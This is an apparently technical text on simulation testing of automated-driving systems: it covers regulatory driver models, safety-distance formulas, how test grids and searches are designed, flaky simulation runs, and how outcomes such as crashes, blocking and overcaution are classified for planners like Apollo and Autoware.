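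UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. The 2020 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The regulation requires the system to avoid only the crashes that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. An annex describes a model of this driver for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals something slower.

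ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, uses the same idea, under which vehicles should be safe in situations that are reasonably foreseeable and that such a driver could prevent. The standard also provides test situations, which Kim and colleagues used to define 32 ways for other vehicles to move around the ego vehicle.

In a cut-in, the model driver notices the other car once it has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and another 0.75 s passes before the car starts to brake. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a dry road. The situation counts as dangerous only if the cars would collide within 2 s at their current speeds.

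Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when a car from the next lane moves in front of it at a steady 12 m/s. The gap closes at 8 m/s until the ego vehicle's driver brakes.

| Stage | Time taken | Gap closes by | Speed difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m | 8.0 m/s |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.0 m | 8.0 m/s |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.3 m | 5.7 m/s |
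| Full braking | 0.75 s | 2.2 m | 0 m/s |

The total is 15.7 m. The crash counts as preventable if the gap was larger than that when the driver noticed the other car, and as unpreventable if it was smaller. At a speed difference of 4 m/s, the threshold drops to 6.7 m. Repeating the calculation for many gaps and speed differences gives a chart with a preventable and an unpreventable region, much like the predicted version of an outcome map. But the boundary depends on a human driver's abilities, so it is the same for every autopilot.

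The 2020 text also has a shorter rule for cut-ins. It applies from the moment the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking, provided the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. The system must then avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than the speed difference divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. In our example the threshold is 1.02 s, or a gap of 8.1 m. This gap is shorter than 15.7 m mainly because it is measured later, when the other car is already partly in the lane.

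### Braking earlier and sharing responsibility

The model driver waits until there is a danger and then brakes hard. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the fuzzy safety model, in which the driver instead anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model is "fuzzy" because it grades risk from 0 to 1 instead of classifying a situation as safe or unsafe. The 2022 amendment includes it as an alternative.

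The model uses two grades of risk. The precautionary grade rises when the ego vehicle could not stop in time if the car ahead suddenly braked hard, and it leads to braking of up to 4 m/s². The critical grade rises when the ego vehicle is about to hit the car ahead even if that car keeps its speed, and it increases the braking to as much as 6 m/s².

In the example, the gap closes by 6 m during the model's reaction time of 0.75 s. Matching the other car's speed then takes another 8 m at 4 m/s², or 5.3 m at 6 m/s². The critical grade therefore starts to rise when the gap is 14 m and reaches its maximum at 11.3 m. At 15.7 m, the model is already braking at 4 m/s² as a precaution. If the model starts to react when the competent driver first notices the cut-in, this braking is just enough to avoid the crash, with about half the braking force.

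Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, assigns responsibility by rules of conduct. Its central rule sets a minimum distance to the car ahead. The distance must be long enough for the following car to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

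Here v and v_f are the speeds of the following car and the car ahead, and ρ is the following car's response time. The following car's maximum acceleration during that time is a, and the minimum braking it must then apply is b. B is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. The model does not specify values for ρ, a, b and B. With a response time of 0.75 s, no acceleration, b at 6 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the minimum distance in our example is 15 + 33.3 − 9 = 39.3 m.

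A car that cuts in 15.7 m ahead therefore creates the danger. The ego vehicle must still brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. If it does and the cars collide anyway, the other driver is responsible. If it brakes late, it has broken the rule, even if braking on time would not have prevented the crash.

### Searching for a safe response

A tester can also look for a safe response directly by running the same test with a reference controller, a second driving program that serves as the standard. If that program gets through safely, a safe response existed. A constraint solver can instead search for a series of positions and speeds that avoids every other vehicle and stays within the car's limits.

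Li and colleagues describe how a solver can also make tests harder. The tester starts with a safe scenario and adds a vehicle that blocks the ego vehicle's original path. The solver then searches for another path. The tester keeps adding vehicles until the solver finds no path, and the last scenario with a solution is the hardest fair test.

If the solver finds a safe response, then one exists, as long as the solver's model of the car is accurate, but a failed search may only mean that the solver was not good enough. Li and colleagues point out that this approach can miss difficult but manageable cases, and that finding a safe response can be as hard as designing an autopilot.

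The drivable area is the set of all positions the ego vehicle could have reached by a given moment without hitting anything, using any combination of steering, braking and acceleration. A program calculates this area for each moment after the start, without searching for a particular route. If the area is empty at some moment, no safe response exists. Adding up the area over time gives a measure of difficulty. In one method that Li and colleagues cite, the other vehicles move at constant speed and an optimisation program adjusts the starting positions to minimise this total.

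These programs usually simplify the car's movement in a way that makes the area slightly too large. An empty area then reliably means the crash was unavoidable, but a very small area might contain no route that a real car could follow. The method also allows the car to respond instantly. In our example, immediate full braking at 7.6 m/s² would avoid a crash even if the gap were only 4.2 m, and swerving might avoid one with an even smaller gap.

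### Comparing the methods

The braking functions from Li and colleagues can give another answer for the same cut-in. Li and colleagues do not test cut-ins because the ego vehicle has priority in that situation, but the other car's steady speed makes the calculation simple. Under Apollo's limits on braking and jerk, removing a speed difference of 8 m/s takes 12.3 m.

Suppose Apollo crashes after another car cuts in 14 m ahead. Under the competent driver model, the crash counts as unavoidable because a person would have needed 15.7 m. Apollo's own braking limits leave 1.7 m to spare, so by that standard the crash was avoidable and counts as a defect. With a gap of 10 m, the crash counts as unavoidable under both methods, but the drivable area still contains a path that avoids the crash.

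| Method | What it assumes | What it can wrongly excuse | What it can wrongly blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent driver | 1.15 s before braking, then up to 0.774 g on a dry road | Slow reactions by a system that could beat a human | A car that cannot brake that hard |
| Fuzzy safety model | Early braking, up to 6 m/s² | Crashes that harder braking would have prevented | A car that could not see the cut-in coming |
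| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Response time and braking rates that the tester chooses | A car that did the minimum but could have done more | Late braking in a crash that nothing could have prevented |
| Reference controller or solver | A search good enough to find any safe response | Crashes where the search failed | A car with weaker brakes or less information than the reference |
| Drivable area | An instant response and full knowledge of how others will move | Very little, apart from braking or steering beyond the assumed limits | Crashes with an escape that no driver could have found in time |
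| Calculation by Li and colleagues | The autopilot's own braking and acceleration | An autopilot with needlessly gentle settings | Crashes due to an unavoidable delay in sensing |

The calculation from the autopilot's own limits works well for merges and crossings. Reaction time matters little there because the ego vehicle decides when to go, the other vehicles follow the rules, and the tester supplies their positions. The calculation works less well when another driver does something unexpected, because some delay is then unavoidable. The driver models suit that case better, but their reaction times come from people, and a regulator could reasonably demand faster reactions from a machine.

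None of these methods accounts for how the ego vehicle got into the situation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this an essential part of safe driving. A car that stays in another driver's blind spot makes a cut-in more likely, and one that brakes hard to avoid a crash may be hit from behind. Their proposed assessment therefore has two parts. One tests basic skills at several levels of risk, in situations that human drivers should handle reliably. The other measures crash rates in simulated traffic where danger can develop naturally. They also cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles followed neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour. If that is right, testers should spend much of their time on ordinary situations, where it is usually clear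 that a safe response existed.

### The UN's general regulation

Regulation 157 covers only motorway lane keeping and lane changes. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for it, has drafted a general regulation on automated driving systems and aims to adopt it in June 2026. The draft has one version for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and another for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN regulations adopted in June usually take effect the following January, as Regulation 157 and its 2022 amendment did, so even on schedule the general regulation would not apply before January 2027.

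The forum's 2024 guidelines, which form the basis of the draft, keep the competent and careful driver as the general standard but do not apply one reaction time and braking rate to every situation. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe where it is meant to operate. Its scenarios must cover normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and its evidence must combine simulation with track and road tests. Manufacturers who rely on simulation must also show that their simulator is accurate enough for the purpose.

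An outcome map could be part of that evidence for merges and crossings, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why the autopilot's own braking and acceleration limits are a suitable standard.

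## Laying out the grid and running the simulations

The critical values show roughly where an autopilot should switch from waiting to going, but the tester still has to choose which cells to run. In 2024, Li and colleagues built each map as follows:

1. Choose an ego speed. They used steps of 5 m/s, from 0 to 15 m/s for merges and yield-sign crossings, from 5 to 20 m/s for lane changes, and from 0 to 20 m/s at traffic lights.
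2. Place the ego vehicle one braking distance from the critical zone, so that x_e = B(v_e). In a lane change, the braking distance applies to the gap to the vehicle ahead.
3. Vary x_a and x_f from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, and add a row and a column at the critical values. They considered vehicles more than 320 m away too distant to create a critical situation.
4. Add finer steps wherever the outcome changes from waiting to going. For Apollo's merges, these were mostly 5 or 10 m.

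For merges and lane changes, the grid leaves out cells where x_a + x_f is less than the arriving vehicle's braking distance. That sum is the distance between the arriving and front vehicles, so in those cells the two would collide even if the ego vehicle never moved. Crossings don't need this rule because the arriving vehicle's route does not lead to the front vehicle.

### What a finer grid costs

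For Apollo's merges from rest, the 40 m grid has 9 × 9 = 81 cells, and removing the impossible ones leaves 78. Refinement increased the total to 228. A uniform 5 m grid would have 65 × 65 = 4,225 cells, or 4,147 after removals, about 18 times as many as the refined grid.

The difference matters because detailed simulation is slow. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one test in a high-fidelity simulator took between tens of seconds and several minutes. At one minute per run, the refined map takes under four hours and the uniform one almost three days. Apollo's merge maps for all four speeds took about 1,000 runs, compared with about 16,600 on uniform grids.

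Each added parameter multiplies the number of cells to simulate. If the tester also varied a third distance over the same range in 5 m steps, the uniform grid would grow to about 275,000 cells, and a fourth distance would bring it to almost 18 million. Refinement helps less as parameters are added. With two parameters, the boundary between waiting and going is a line, which the tester has to locate in 65 columns at 5 m resolution. With three, it is a surface, and the number of columns rises to 4,225 (65 × 65).

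Real test plans can grow large quickly. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a simple search space and a larger one for the same scenario. The simple one varies another vehicle's position over 160 m in steps of 5 m and its speed from 35 to 65 km/h in steps of 5 km/h, which gives 231 tests. The larger one widens the speed range to 3 to 100 km/h and adds the delay of a trigger, in steps of 1 s, and its position, in steps of 5 m, which gives 65,340 tests.

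### Defects that fall between grid points

The procedure adds finer steps to the 40 m grid where Apollo switches from waiting to going. The testers found Apollo's crashes at 90 m when merging from rest only because the crashes lie at this switch. The 40 m grid alone would have missed them, because its nearest rows are at 80 and 120 m.

The initial grid can miss a defect elsewhere. If a 10 m wide band of crashes lies at a random position in a region where the autopilot otherwise proceeds safely, a 40 m grid has a 25% chance of putting a row through it. For a 10 m by 10 m patch, the chance of a grid point landing inside is about 6%. If every grid point misses the defect, the outcomes around it all agree, so the procedure never refines the grid there.

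The maps for end-to-end autopilots contain isolated crashes of this kind. In January 2025, Li and colleagues ran InterFuser's merge from rest five times with x_a at 25 m and x_f at 240 m. One run crashed, although every run in the neighbouring cells was safe. A grid that skipped this cell, or tested it only once, would probably have missed the crash.

These later maps also have very uneven resolution. Because the autopilots are slow, the team varied x_a only from 0 to 40 m, mostly in steps of 5 m or less, and extended the range to 520 m if the car never went. They varied x_f from 0 to 520 m, mostly in steps of 40 m. When InterFuser merges at 4 m/s, it always waits if the front vehicle is 2.3 m beyond the merging point. It goes if the front vehicle is 40 m beyond and x_a is long enough. The team doesn't know where between those two distances it switches. Because the steps are uneven, the share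 of cells with crashes is also not the share of starting conditions that cause crashes.

Even a complete grid of simulations tests only one point in each cell. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares ways of testing robot software on a grid of 5,075 cells. One strategy tested every cell at least once and still missed four of the known failure patterns, because different inputs in the same cell can cause different failures.

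### Finding the boundary by bisection

Bisection finds a boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The tester chooses a column of the map and runs a simulation at each end. The car should wait at the near end and go at the far end. The next run is halfway between them. If the car waits there, the boundary is further out, and if it goes, the boundary is closer in. The tester repeats this until the interval is small enough.

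*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses the same idea to find two nearby driving states, one from which a driving model succeeds and one from which it fails. The search works through a series of states and depends on each being more difficult than the last.

Narrowing a 320 m range to 5 m takes six halvings. With one run at each end of the range, a column needs eight runs instead of 65. All 65 columns of a 5 m grid would need about 520 runs, roughly an eighth of the full grid. The table applies the method to two of Apollo's merge maps, using the outcomes Li and colleagues recorded with the front vehicle 120 m beyond the merging point. A crash counts as going because the car did not wait.

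| Run | From rest: x_a | Outcome | At 15 m/s: x_a | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | waited | 0 m | waited |
| 2 | 320 m | went safely | 320 m | went safely |
| 3 | 160 m | went safely | 160 m | went safely |
| 4 | 80 m | waited | 80 m | went safely |
| 5 | 120 m | went safely | 40 m | waited |
| 6 | 100 m | went safely | 60 m | waited |
| 7 | 90 m | crashed | 70 m | went safely |
| 8 | 85 m | waited | 65 m | waited |

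From rest, bisection works well and also finds a crash, because the crashes lie right next to the boundary. At 15 m/s, Apollo goes when the arriving vehicle is 70 to 85 m away, waits from 90 to 155 m, and goes again from 160 m. Bisection finds only the boundary between 65 and 70 m, because the search moves inward after run 4 and never returns to the outer region. That result alone would suggest that Apollo goes at all greater distances.

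Bisection assumes that the outcome changes only once in each column, and an isolated defect breaks that assumption. The plain 40 m grid does better here because it needs only nine runs for the column and includes the rows at 80, 120 and 160 m, where Apollo goes, waits and then goes again.

### Letting a model choose the next test

A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a simulation from earlier runs. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used one to test a motion planner on a straight two-lane highway with traffic ahead. Their method has five steps:

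1. Run a few starting tests spread over the whole range. A common rule is two to five tests per parameter.
2. Give each run a score for how dangerous it was, for example by the time left before a collision.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. For every untested condition, this model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty.
4. Draw one random function that is consistent with the model, and choose the condition where that function is highest. This favours conditions that look dangerous but sometimes selects uncertain ones.
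5. Run that test, add the result and return to step 3.

The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid to find failures, such as the car leaving the road. However, Awasthi and colleagues had already located the groups of failures by running the grid, so the search could stop once it had found one failure in each group. A tester without that grid would not know when to stop. Drawing a map would also take more runs, because one failure does not show where its group ends. The tester could run these extra simulations under the conditions where the model is least certain whether the car will wait or go.

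The model predicts similar scores for nearby conditions. In the version that Awasthi and colleagues used, the correlation between the scores of two conditions a distance d apart along one axis is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length estimated from the data. If ℓ is 40 m, the correlation is 0.61 for tests 40 m apart and 0.99 for tests 5 m apart. After two comfortable results at 85 and 95 m, the model would give 90 m a probability close to 1 of being safe. If there were a narrow band of crashes around 90 m, that prediction would be wrong, and the search would be unlikely to test there.

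One remedy is to choose some tests at random. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They trained a neural network to predict failures and retrained it during testing. They chose most tests from the conditions the network flagged as risky, and a fixed share at random. They tried this on two multiplayer games and a simulated walking robot, but not on driving.

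In one game, they ran 150,000 tests with each setting and then measured how well the network ranked failures above successes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.127 with no random tests, 0.156 when a fifth were random and 0.149 when half were. With more random tests, the network tended to flag more of the failures, but the share of flagged conditions that were real failures fell from 35% with no random tests to 15% with half.

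Apollo's merge from rest gives an idea of how many tests this protection requires. The band of crashes covers at most 2.3% of the map's area, so a random test has at most about a 1 in 44 chance of landing in it. If only one test in five is random, and none of the tests chosen using the model land in the band, finding it takes at least about 220 tests on average. The refined grid found it with 228 tests.

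### Searching with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm treats each test as a list of numbers and combines the most dangerous tests to make new ones. Sorokin and colleagues used a widely used version called NSGA-II, which can pursue several objectives at once. It starts with a population of 10 to 20 tests spread over the search space and repeats these steps until the time runs out:

1. Simulate each test and calculate its fitness, a measure of how close it came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles.
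2. Choose parent tests, favouring those with higher fitness.
3. Combine the parents' values and change some of them slightly to create new tests.
4. Simulate the new tests and keep the fittest for the next round.

The team contributed a way to choose a simulator for each test. A simple simulator, which gives the autopilot perfect information and simplifies the car's physics, ran between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as a detailed one. Before the search, the team ran a sample of tests in both and trained a classifier to predict when they would give the same pass-or-fail result. During the search, the team used the simple simulator if the classifier predicted a matching result with high confidence, and the detailed one otherwise.

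The experiments covered two driving systems and three scenarios, with six searches per configuration and time limits of 2.5 to 6 hours. On average, the method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as the same search using that simulator alone, and needed 31% fewer detailed simulations. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gains. Both searches used a genetic algorithm, so these figures do not measure how much one saves over a grid.

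A genetic search depends on near misses to guide it towards failures. If an autopilot keeps comfortable margins until the exact conditions that trigger a defect, tests close to those conditions gain no fitness from being close, and the search can find the defect only through a lucky random change. The choice of simulator adds another risk, because the search will miss a failure that occurs only in the detailed simulator if the classifier wrongly predicts that the simulators agree.

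All these methods concentrate runs where earlier results look interesting, so none can replace a basic grid for mapping the whole area. A sensible combination is to run the coarse grid first, then refine around every change of outcome and place some of the remaining runs at random points. Bisection can then locate a change between two neighbouring grid points, where a second change is less likely.

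### Connecting the autopilots to the simulator

In each simulation cycle, the simulator sends every autopilot the current situation, the autopilots compute for a fixed time, and the simulator moves the vehicles accordingly. Carla's own autopilot fits directly into this cycle. Apollo and Autoware exchange data through separate communication software, called Cyber RT in Apollo and ROS 2 in Autoware. Li and colleagues wrote a bridge that translates between this software and Carla. For LGSVL's autopilot, they adapted an existing test framework instead.

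The autopilots also need detailed road maps, and each of the four uses a different format: OpenDRIVE for Carla, Lanelet2 for Autoware, and their own formats for Apollo and LGSVL. The maps that came with Carla did not cover all four formats, so the team built the roads for the four traffic situations in every format. If an autopilot's map placed the merging point 5 m from its position in the simulator, every distance would be wrong by a full step of the refined grid.

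The Carla Leaderboard starts all cars from a standstill. Li and colleagues, who adapted its software to test end-to-end autopilots, modified the simulator so that a run could begin at 4 m/s. This saves the time needed to drive to the starting point, but it assumes that a car placed there in motion behaves like one that drove there.

They also changed it to let several vehicles each follow their own route under their own autopilot. Most simulators allow only one such vehicle and move the others by script. Carla's ScenarioRunner module, another common set-up, has the tester specify the other vehicles' behaviour through a Python interface. Vehicles with an autopilot react more realistically, but their decisions also affect the map.

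Apollo's strange pattern at 15 m/s shows how much the arriving vehicle's behaviour can affect the results. The ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road in all of these runs. When the arriving vehicle, also driven by Apollo, started 90 to 155 m away, it had time to move sideways within the lane and pass in front of the waiting ego vehicle. When it started 65 to 80 m away, it had too little time for this, so it stopped before the merging point and let the ego vehicle in. The band of waiting at 90 to 155 m therefore depends partly on the arriving vehicle's planner. A scripted arriving vehicle at constant speed would better match the calculation of the critical values and make the ego vehicle's behaviour easier to interpret.

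A tester should also check that a run produced the intended situation. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) check whether the car obeyed the safety rule in each Carla run and whether the other vehicles moved as the test required. Only runs that match the planned scenario count towards coverage, and the software reports the rest separately. For an outcome map, this check would catch a run in which the car started at the wrong speed, so that its result belongs on a different map.

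### Why the same test can end differently

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing in the test has changed. Estimates of how common this is in driving simulation vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises work by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in Carla were potentially flaky. On a map with 228 cells, the number of unreliable cells would range from about two at a rate of 1% to 76 at a rate of one third.

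Repeated runs often differ even when the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, is fixed to make them identical. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between repeated Carla runs even with the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

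The autopilot can also make results hard to reproduce. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many failures from tests of Apollo in SVL (a later name for the LGSVL simulator) could not be fully reproduced, mainly because Apollo behaved differently from run to run. The simulator also became slower and less responsive during long series of tests. This matters because, with multithreading on, Apollo's behaviour depends on how fast its modules run.

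| Source of variation | Where it occurred | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random values in the autopilot | Autopilots of Carla and LGSVL | Set Carla's random seed and LGSVL's aggression setting to 1 |
| Timing of software modules | Apollo and Autoware | Turn off Apollo's multithreading and run Autoware's modules in a fixed order |
| Different sensor data for the same situation | Carla with end-to-end autopilots | Run each test several times |
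| Slowdown over many runs | Apollo in SVL | Restart the simulator regularly |

Li and colleagues used the settings in the first two rows for their 2024 maps. Restarting the simulator is a general precaution, and Sorokin and colleagues built in automatic restarts to recover from interruptions. Running the cells in random order also prevents a gradual slowdown from appearing on the map as a pattern in the last few rows.

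### When to repeat a run

Fixed settings make a crash reproducible, so developers can study it and check whether a repair works. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware's fixed order produces only one of its possible behaviours. If the car on the road runs its modules with variable timing, it may crash in cells where the test version always passed. In that case, repeated runs with normal timing would be more informative. Where the variation comes from random values, the tester can repeat the map with several known seeds, which covers more behaviours and keeps each run reproducible.

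Li and colleagues ran each cell five times for end-to-end autopilots, so InterFuser's map for merging from rest took more than 800 runs to fill fewer than 170 cells.

Five runs are more likely to catch a frequent failure than a rare one. If the car crashes in one run out of five, the chance of seeing at least one crash in five runs is 67%. For a failure that happens once in ten runs, the chance is 41%. Five safe runs don't rule out even a 45% crash rate, because at that rate all five would still be safe about one time in 20. A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-five failure. Running each of Apollo's 228 cells 14 times would take 3,192 runs, about three quarters as many as a single pass over the uniform 5 m grid.

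The tester therefore has to choose between more cells and more repetitions. One reasonable compromise is to run every cell once or twice, then repeat those near a change of outcome and those whose outcomes differ from those of their neighbours. This saves many runs, but it will miss rare crashes in areas that look safe.

The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests before building its dataset. Doing so would be a mistake on an outcome map, because mixed results in a cell may come from an autopilot that goes in some runs and waits in others. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. Agreement makes a simulator fault less likely, but the two simulators may model the car differently, so the tester would need to measure the car's braking and acceleration in each before comparing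 maps.

Variation between runs also makes the methods that reduce the number of runs less reliable. A single misleading result can send bisection into the wrong half of the interval, and the method never rechecks the other half. A genetic algorithm may breed new tests from one that looked dangerous only by chance. A Gaussian process is less affected because it can treat each score as partly noise, but it may then treat a real, isolated crash as noise too. Repeating any run that gives a surprising result before the search uses that result reduces all three problems.

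## Sorting each run into safe, unsafe or stalled

When a run ends, a program called the oracle assigns the outcome that goes into the map. It uses the recorded positions, speeds and traffic-light colours to work out whether the ego vehicle waited or went, and whether it crashed or broke a rule.

### Waiting or going

At merges and yield-sign crossings, Li and colleagues count a run as progress if the ego vehicle reaches the critical zone before the arriving vehicle, and as caution otherwise. At traffic lights, progress means accelerating to cross.

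The label depends on which vehicle gets there first, regardless of how it does so. For example, when Apollo merged at 15 m/s only because the arriving vehicle had stopped for it, the run still counted as safe progress.

At crossings, the published labels don't quite follow the stated rule. When Apollo started from rest with the arriving vehicle 240 m away, it drove into the zone, stopped there and let the other car pass. Apollo reached the zone first, so the run should count as "progress", but the map labels it "caution". The commentary on the results suggests that the label depends on which vehicle first reaches the conflict point, where the two paths cross inside the zone. Anyone repeating the tests would have to use that point to get the same maps.

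### Four rules and nine outcomes

The oracle checks four rules at every step of the simulation:

1. Two vehicles must not be in the critical zone at the same time.
2. The ego vehicle must not stop inside the zone.
3. The ego vehicle must not enter the zone on red.
4. The ego vehicle must not still be in the zone when the light for the side road turns green.

Rules 1 and 2 apply to both kinds of crossing, and rules 3 and 4 apply only to traffic lights. None of these rules applies to merges or lane changes, where the zone is a single point.

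With the signal timing used in these tests, a car breaks rule 3 if it enters the junction after 3 s and rule 4 if it is still inside after 5 s. Apollo's runs include violations of each rule alone and of both together. At 15 m/s, with the front vehicle 20 m beyond the junction, Apollo entered in time but had to hold back behind that vehicle and left too late, breaking only rule 4. At 20 m/s, with the front vehicle 30 m beyond the junction, it entered on red but left in time, breaking only rule 3. At the same speed, with the front vehicle 25 m beyond the junction, it broke both rules.

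Rule 1 is strict because the zone is 24 m long. A car breaks the rule if its rear bumper is still leaving the zone when another car enters, even if the two never come close to touching. Other breaches are much more serious. In crossings from rest, Carla's autopilot crashed when the arriving vehicle started 18.8 m away, and broke rule 1 without crashing when that vehicle started 19.4 m away.

The table lists the outcomes, and its right-hand column groups them into four classes, which make maps easier to compare. The last outcome comes from the January 2025 tests of end-to-end autopilots, in which Li and colleagues also found unintended route changes and cars that left the road.

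| Outcome | What happened | Simplified class |
|---|---|---|
| Safe caution | The ego vehicle waited and broke no rule | Safe caution |
| Unsafe caution | It let the arriving vehicle go first but broke a rule | None |
| Safe progress | It went and broke no rule | Safe progress |
| Unsafe progress | It went and broke a rule | Unsafe progress |
| Ego vehicle hits arriving vehicle | Crash | Failure |
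| Arriving vehicle hits ego vehicle | Crash | Failure |
| Blocking | It stopped partway, in the arriving vehicle's path | Failure |
| Software failure | The autopilot's software failed during the run | Failure |
| Leaving the route | It took a wrong route or left the road | Failure |

A software failure can be a program crash, but in Apollo's lane changes it mostly meant that the autopilot could not find a feasible path once the car had started the manoeuvre.

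The same behaviour can also get different labels. A car that stops halfway through a lane change is labelled as blocking, but one that stops in the middle of a junction is labelled as breaking rule 2. Either run is labelled as a crash if the arriving vehicle can't brake in time. Counting only the runs labelled as blocking therefore misses many in which a car stopped in another's way.

### Losing sight of unsafe caution

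Unsafe caution does not fit any of the four classes, and on some maps it is the most common outcome. In Apollo's yield-sign crossing from rest, the car waited unsafely in 99 of the 320 cells, went safely in 97, went unsafely in 76 and waited safely in 48. In those 99 cells, Apollo was right to give way, but it waited inside the junction.

Each way of fitting these cells into the simplified map causes a different problem. Counting them as safe caution changes almost a third of the map from unsafe to safe. Counting them as unsafe progress makes Apollo appear to start going when the arriving vehicle is 120 m away, although Apollo gives way at every distance up to 240 m.

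Counting runs with unsafe caution as failures keeps the warning but mixes them with crashes, which need a different fix. A car that waits in the wrong place needs a better stopping point, while one that pulls out into traffic needs a better estimate of the gap. Keeping unsafe caution as a fifth class avoids all three problems.

### Four kinds of standing still

A stationary car can be a case of overcaution, blocking, justified waiting (the car has no safe way to go yet) or deadlock (several vehicles each wait for another to move). All four can look alike from outside.

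Blocking is the easiest to recognise, because one run shows where the car stopped and whose path it obstructed. At 15 m/s, Apollo started a lane change with the arriving vehicle 320 m behind and stopped between the lanes whenever the front vehicle was 35 to 185 m ahead. It completed the lane change when the front vehicle was at least 190 m ahead.

When a car waits at a yield sign, the recording of that one run doesn't show whether it could have pulled out safely, so the tester can't tell whether the wait was justified or overcautious. An outcome map gives the tester two things to compare the run with. The first is the computed limit. If x_a and x_f are both above their critical values, the car had a safe way through. The second is a neighbouring cell. If the autopilot goes safely from a harder starting condition, it should also be able to go from an easier one.

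These comparisons can disagree. In Apollo's merges at 15 m/s with the front vehicle 120 m beyond the merging point, the car waited when the arriving vehicle started 100 m away but went safely when it started 70 m away. Compared with the neighbouring 70 m run, the wait at 100 m looks overcautious. But the calculated critical value is 103.3 m, so by that measure the wait was justified. The calculation is the better guide here, because in the 70 m run Apollo could go only after the arriving vehicle had stopped for it.

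Comparing cells does not help at all if an autopilot never goes. Autoware waited in every cell of its lane-change maps, at all four speeds. Li and colleagues traced this to two features of its planner. While the car is moving, it changes lanes at such a shallow angle that it would hit the vehicle ahead even from 54.3 m away. It can turn more sharply if it first slows to a stop, but then it demands a very large gap behind. Autoware calculates the required distance to the arriving vehicle as

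x_a = 3·v_a + v_a²/2 − v_e²/2

where v_a is the arriving vehicle's speed. With v_a at 22.2 m/s and v_e at zero, this gives 313 m, close to the edge of the map at 320 m. The formula amounts to a 3 s delay followed by braking at only 1 m/s², although Autoware itself can brake at 5 m/s². The computed critical values for these lane changes lie between 75 and 120 m, so they reveal the overcaution that the map alone could not.

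The computed limit doesn't determine how much extra margin is reasonable, and Li and colleagues give no general threshold. They accept that a safe autopilot may wait somewhat beyond the critical values, but they call Autoware overcautious when merging at 5 m/s, where it starts to go only when x_a is about 60 m beyond the critical value.

At traffic lights, the label also depends on the law. Li and colleagues describe Apollo as too cautious because, at 5 m/s, it always stopped when the light turned yellow, even where it could have crossed in time. But in many countries, a driver who can stop safely at a yellow light must stop, and every run starts with just enough room for the car to stop.

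### Judging a single run by driving norms

Sometimes it is obvious without a calculation that a car should not stop, such as when a box is lying beside the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) turned such norms into tests that can identify overcaution from a single run. They note that a collision is easy to define, but there is no clear boundary between situations where it is safe to drive on and situations where it isn't.

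PlanFuzz tests a planner against rules called planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should then keep up. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane. PlanFuzz places objects in different positions that meet these conditions and looks for cases where the planner fails to keep up the required behaviour.

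It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. A manual check found no false alarms.

One of the flaws made Apollo 5.0 treat an empty lane as blocked. Apollo kept 0.4 m clear of any stationary object, so a box just outside each edge of a 2.7 m wide lane left 1.9 m, less than the 2.11 m it assumed it needed. On a single-lane road, it stopped permanently.

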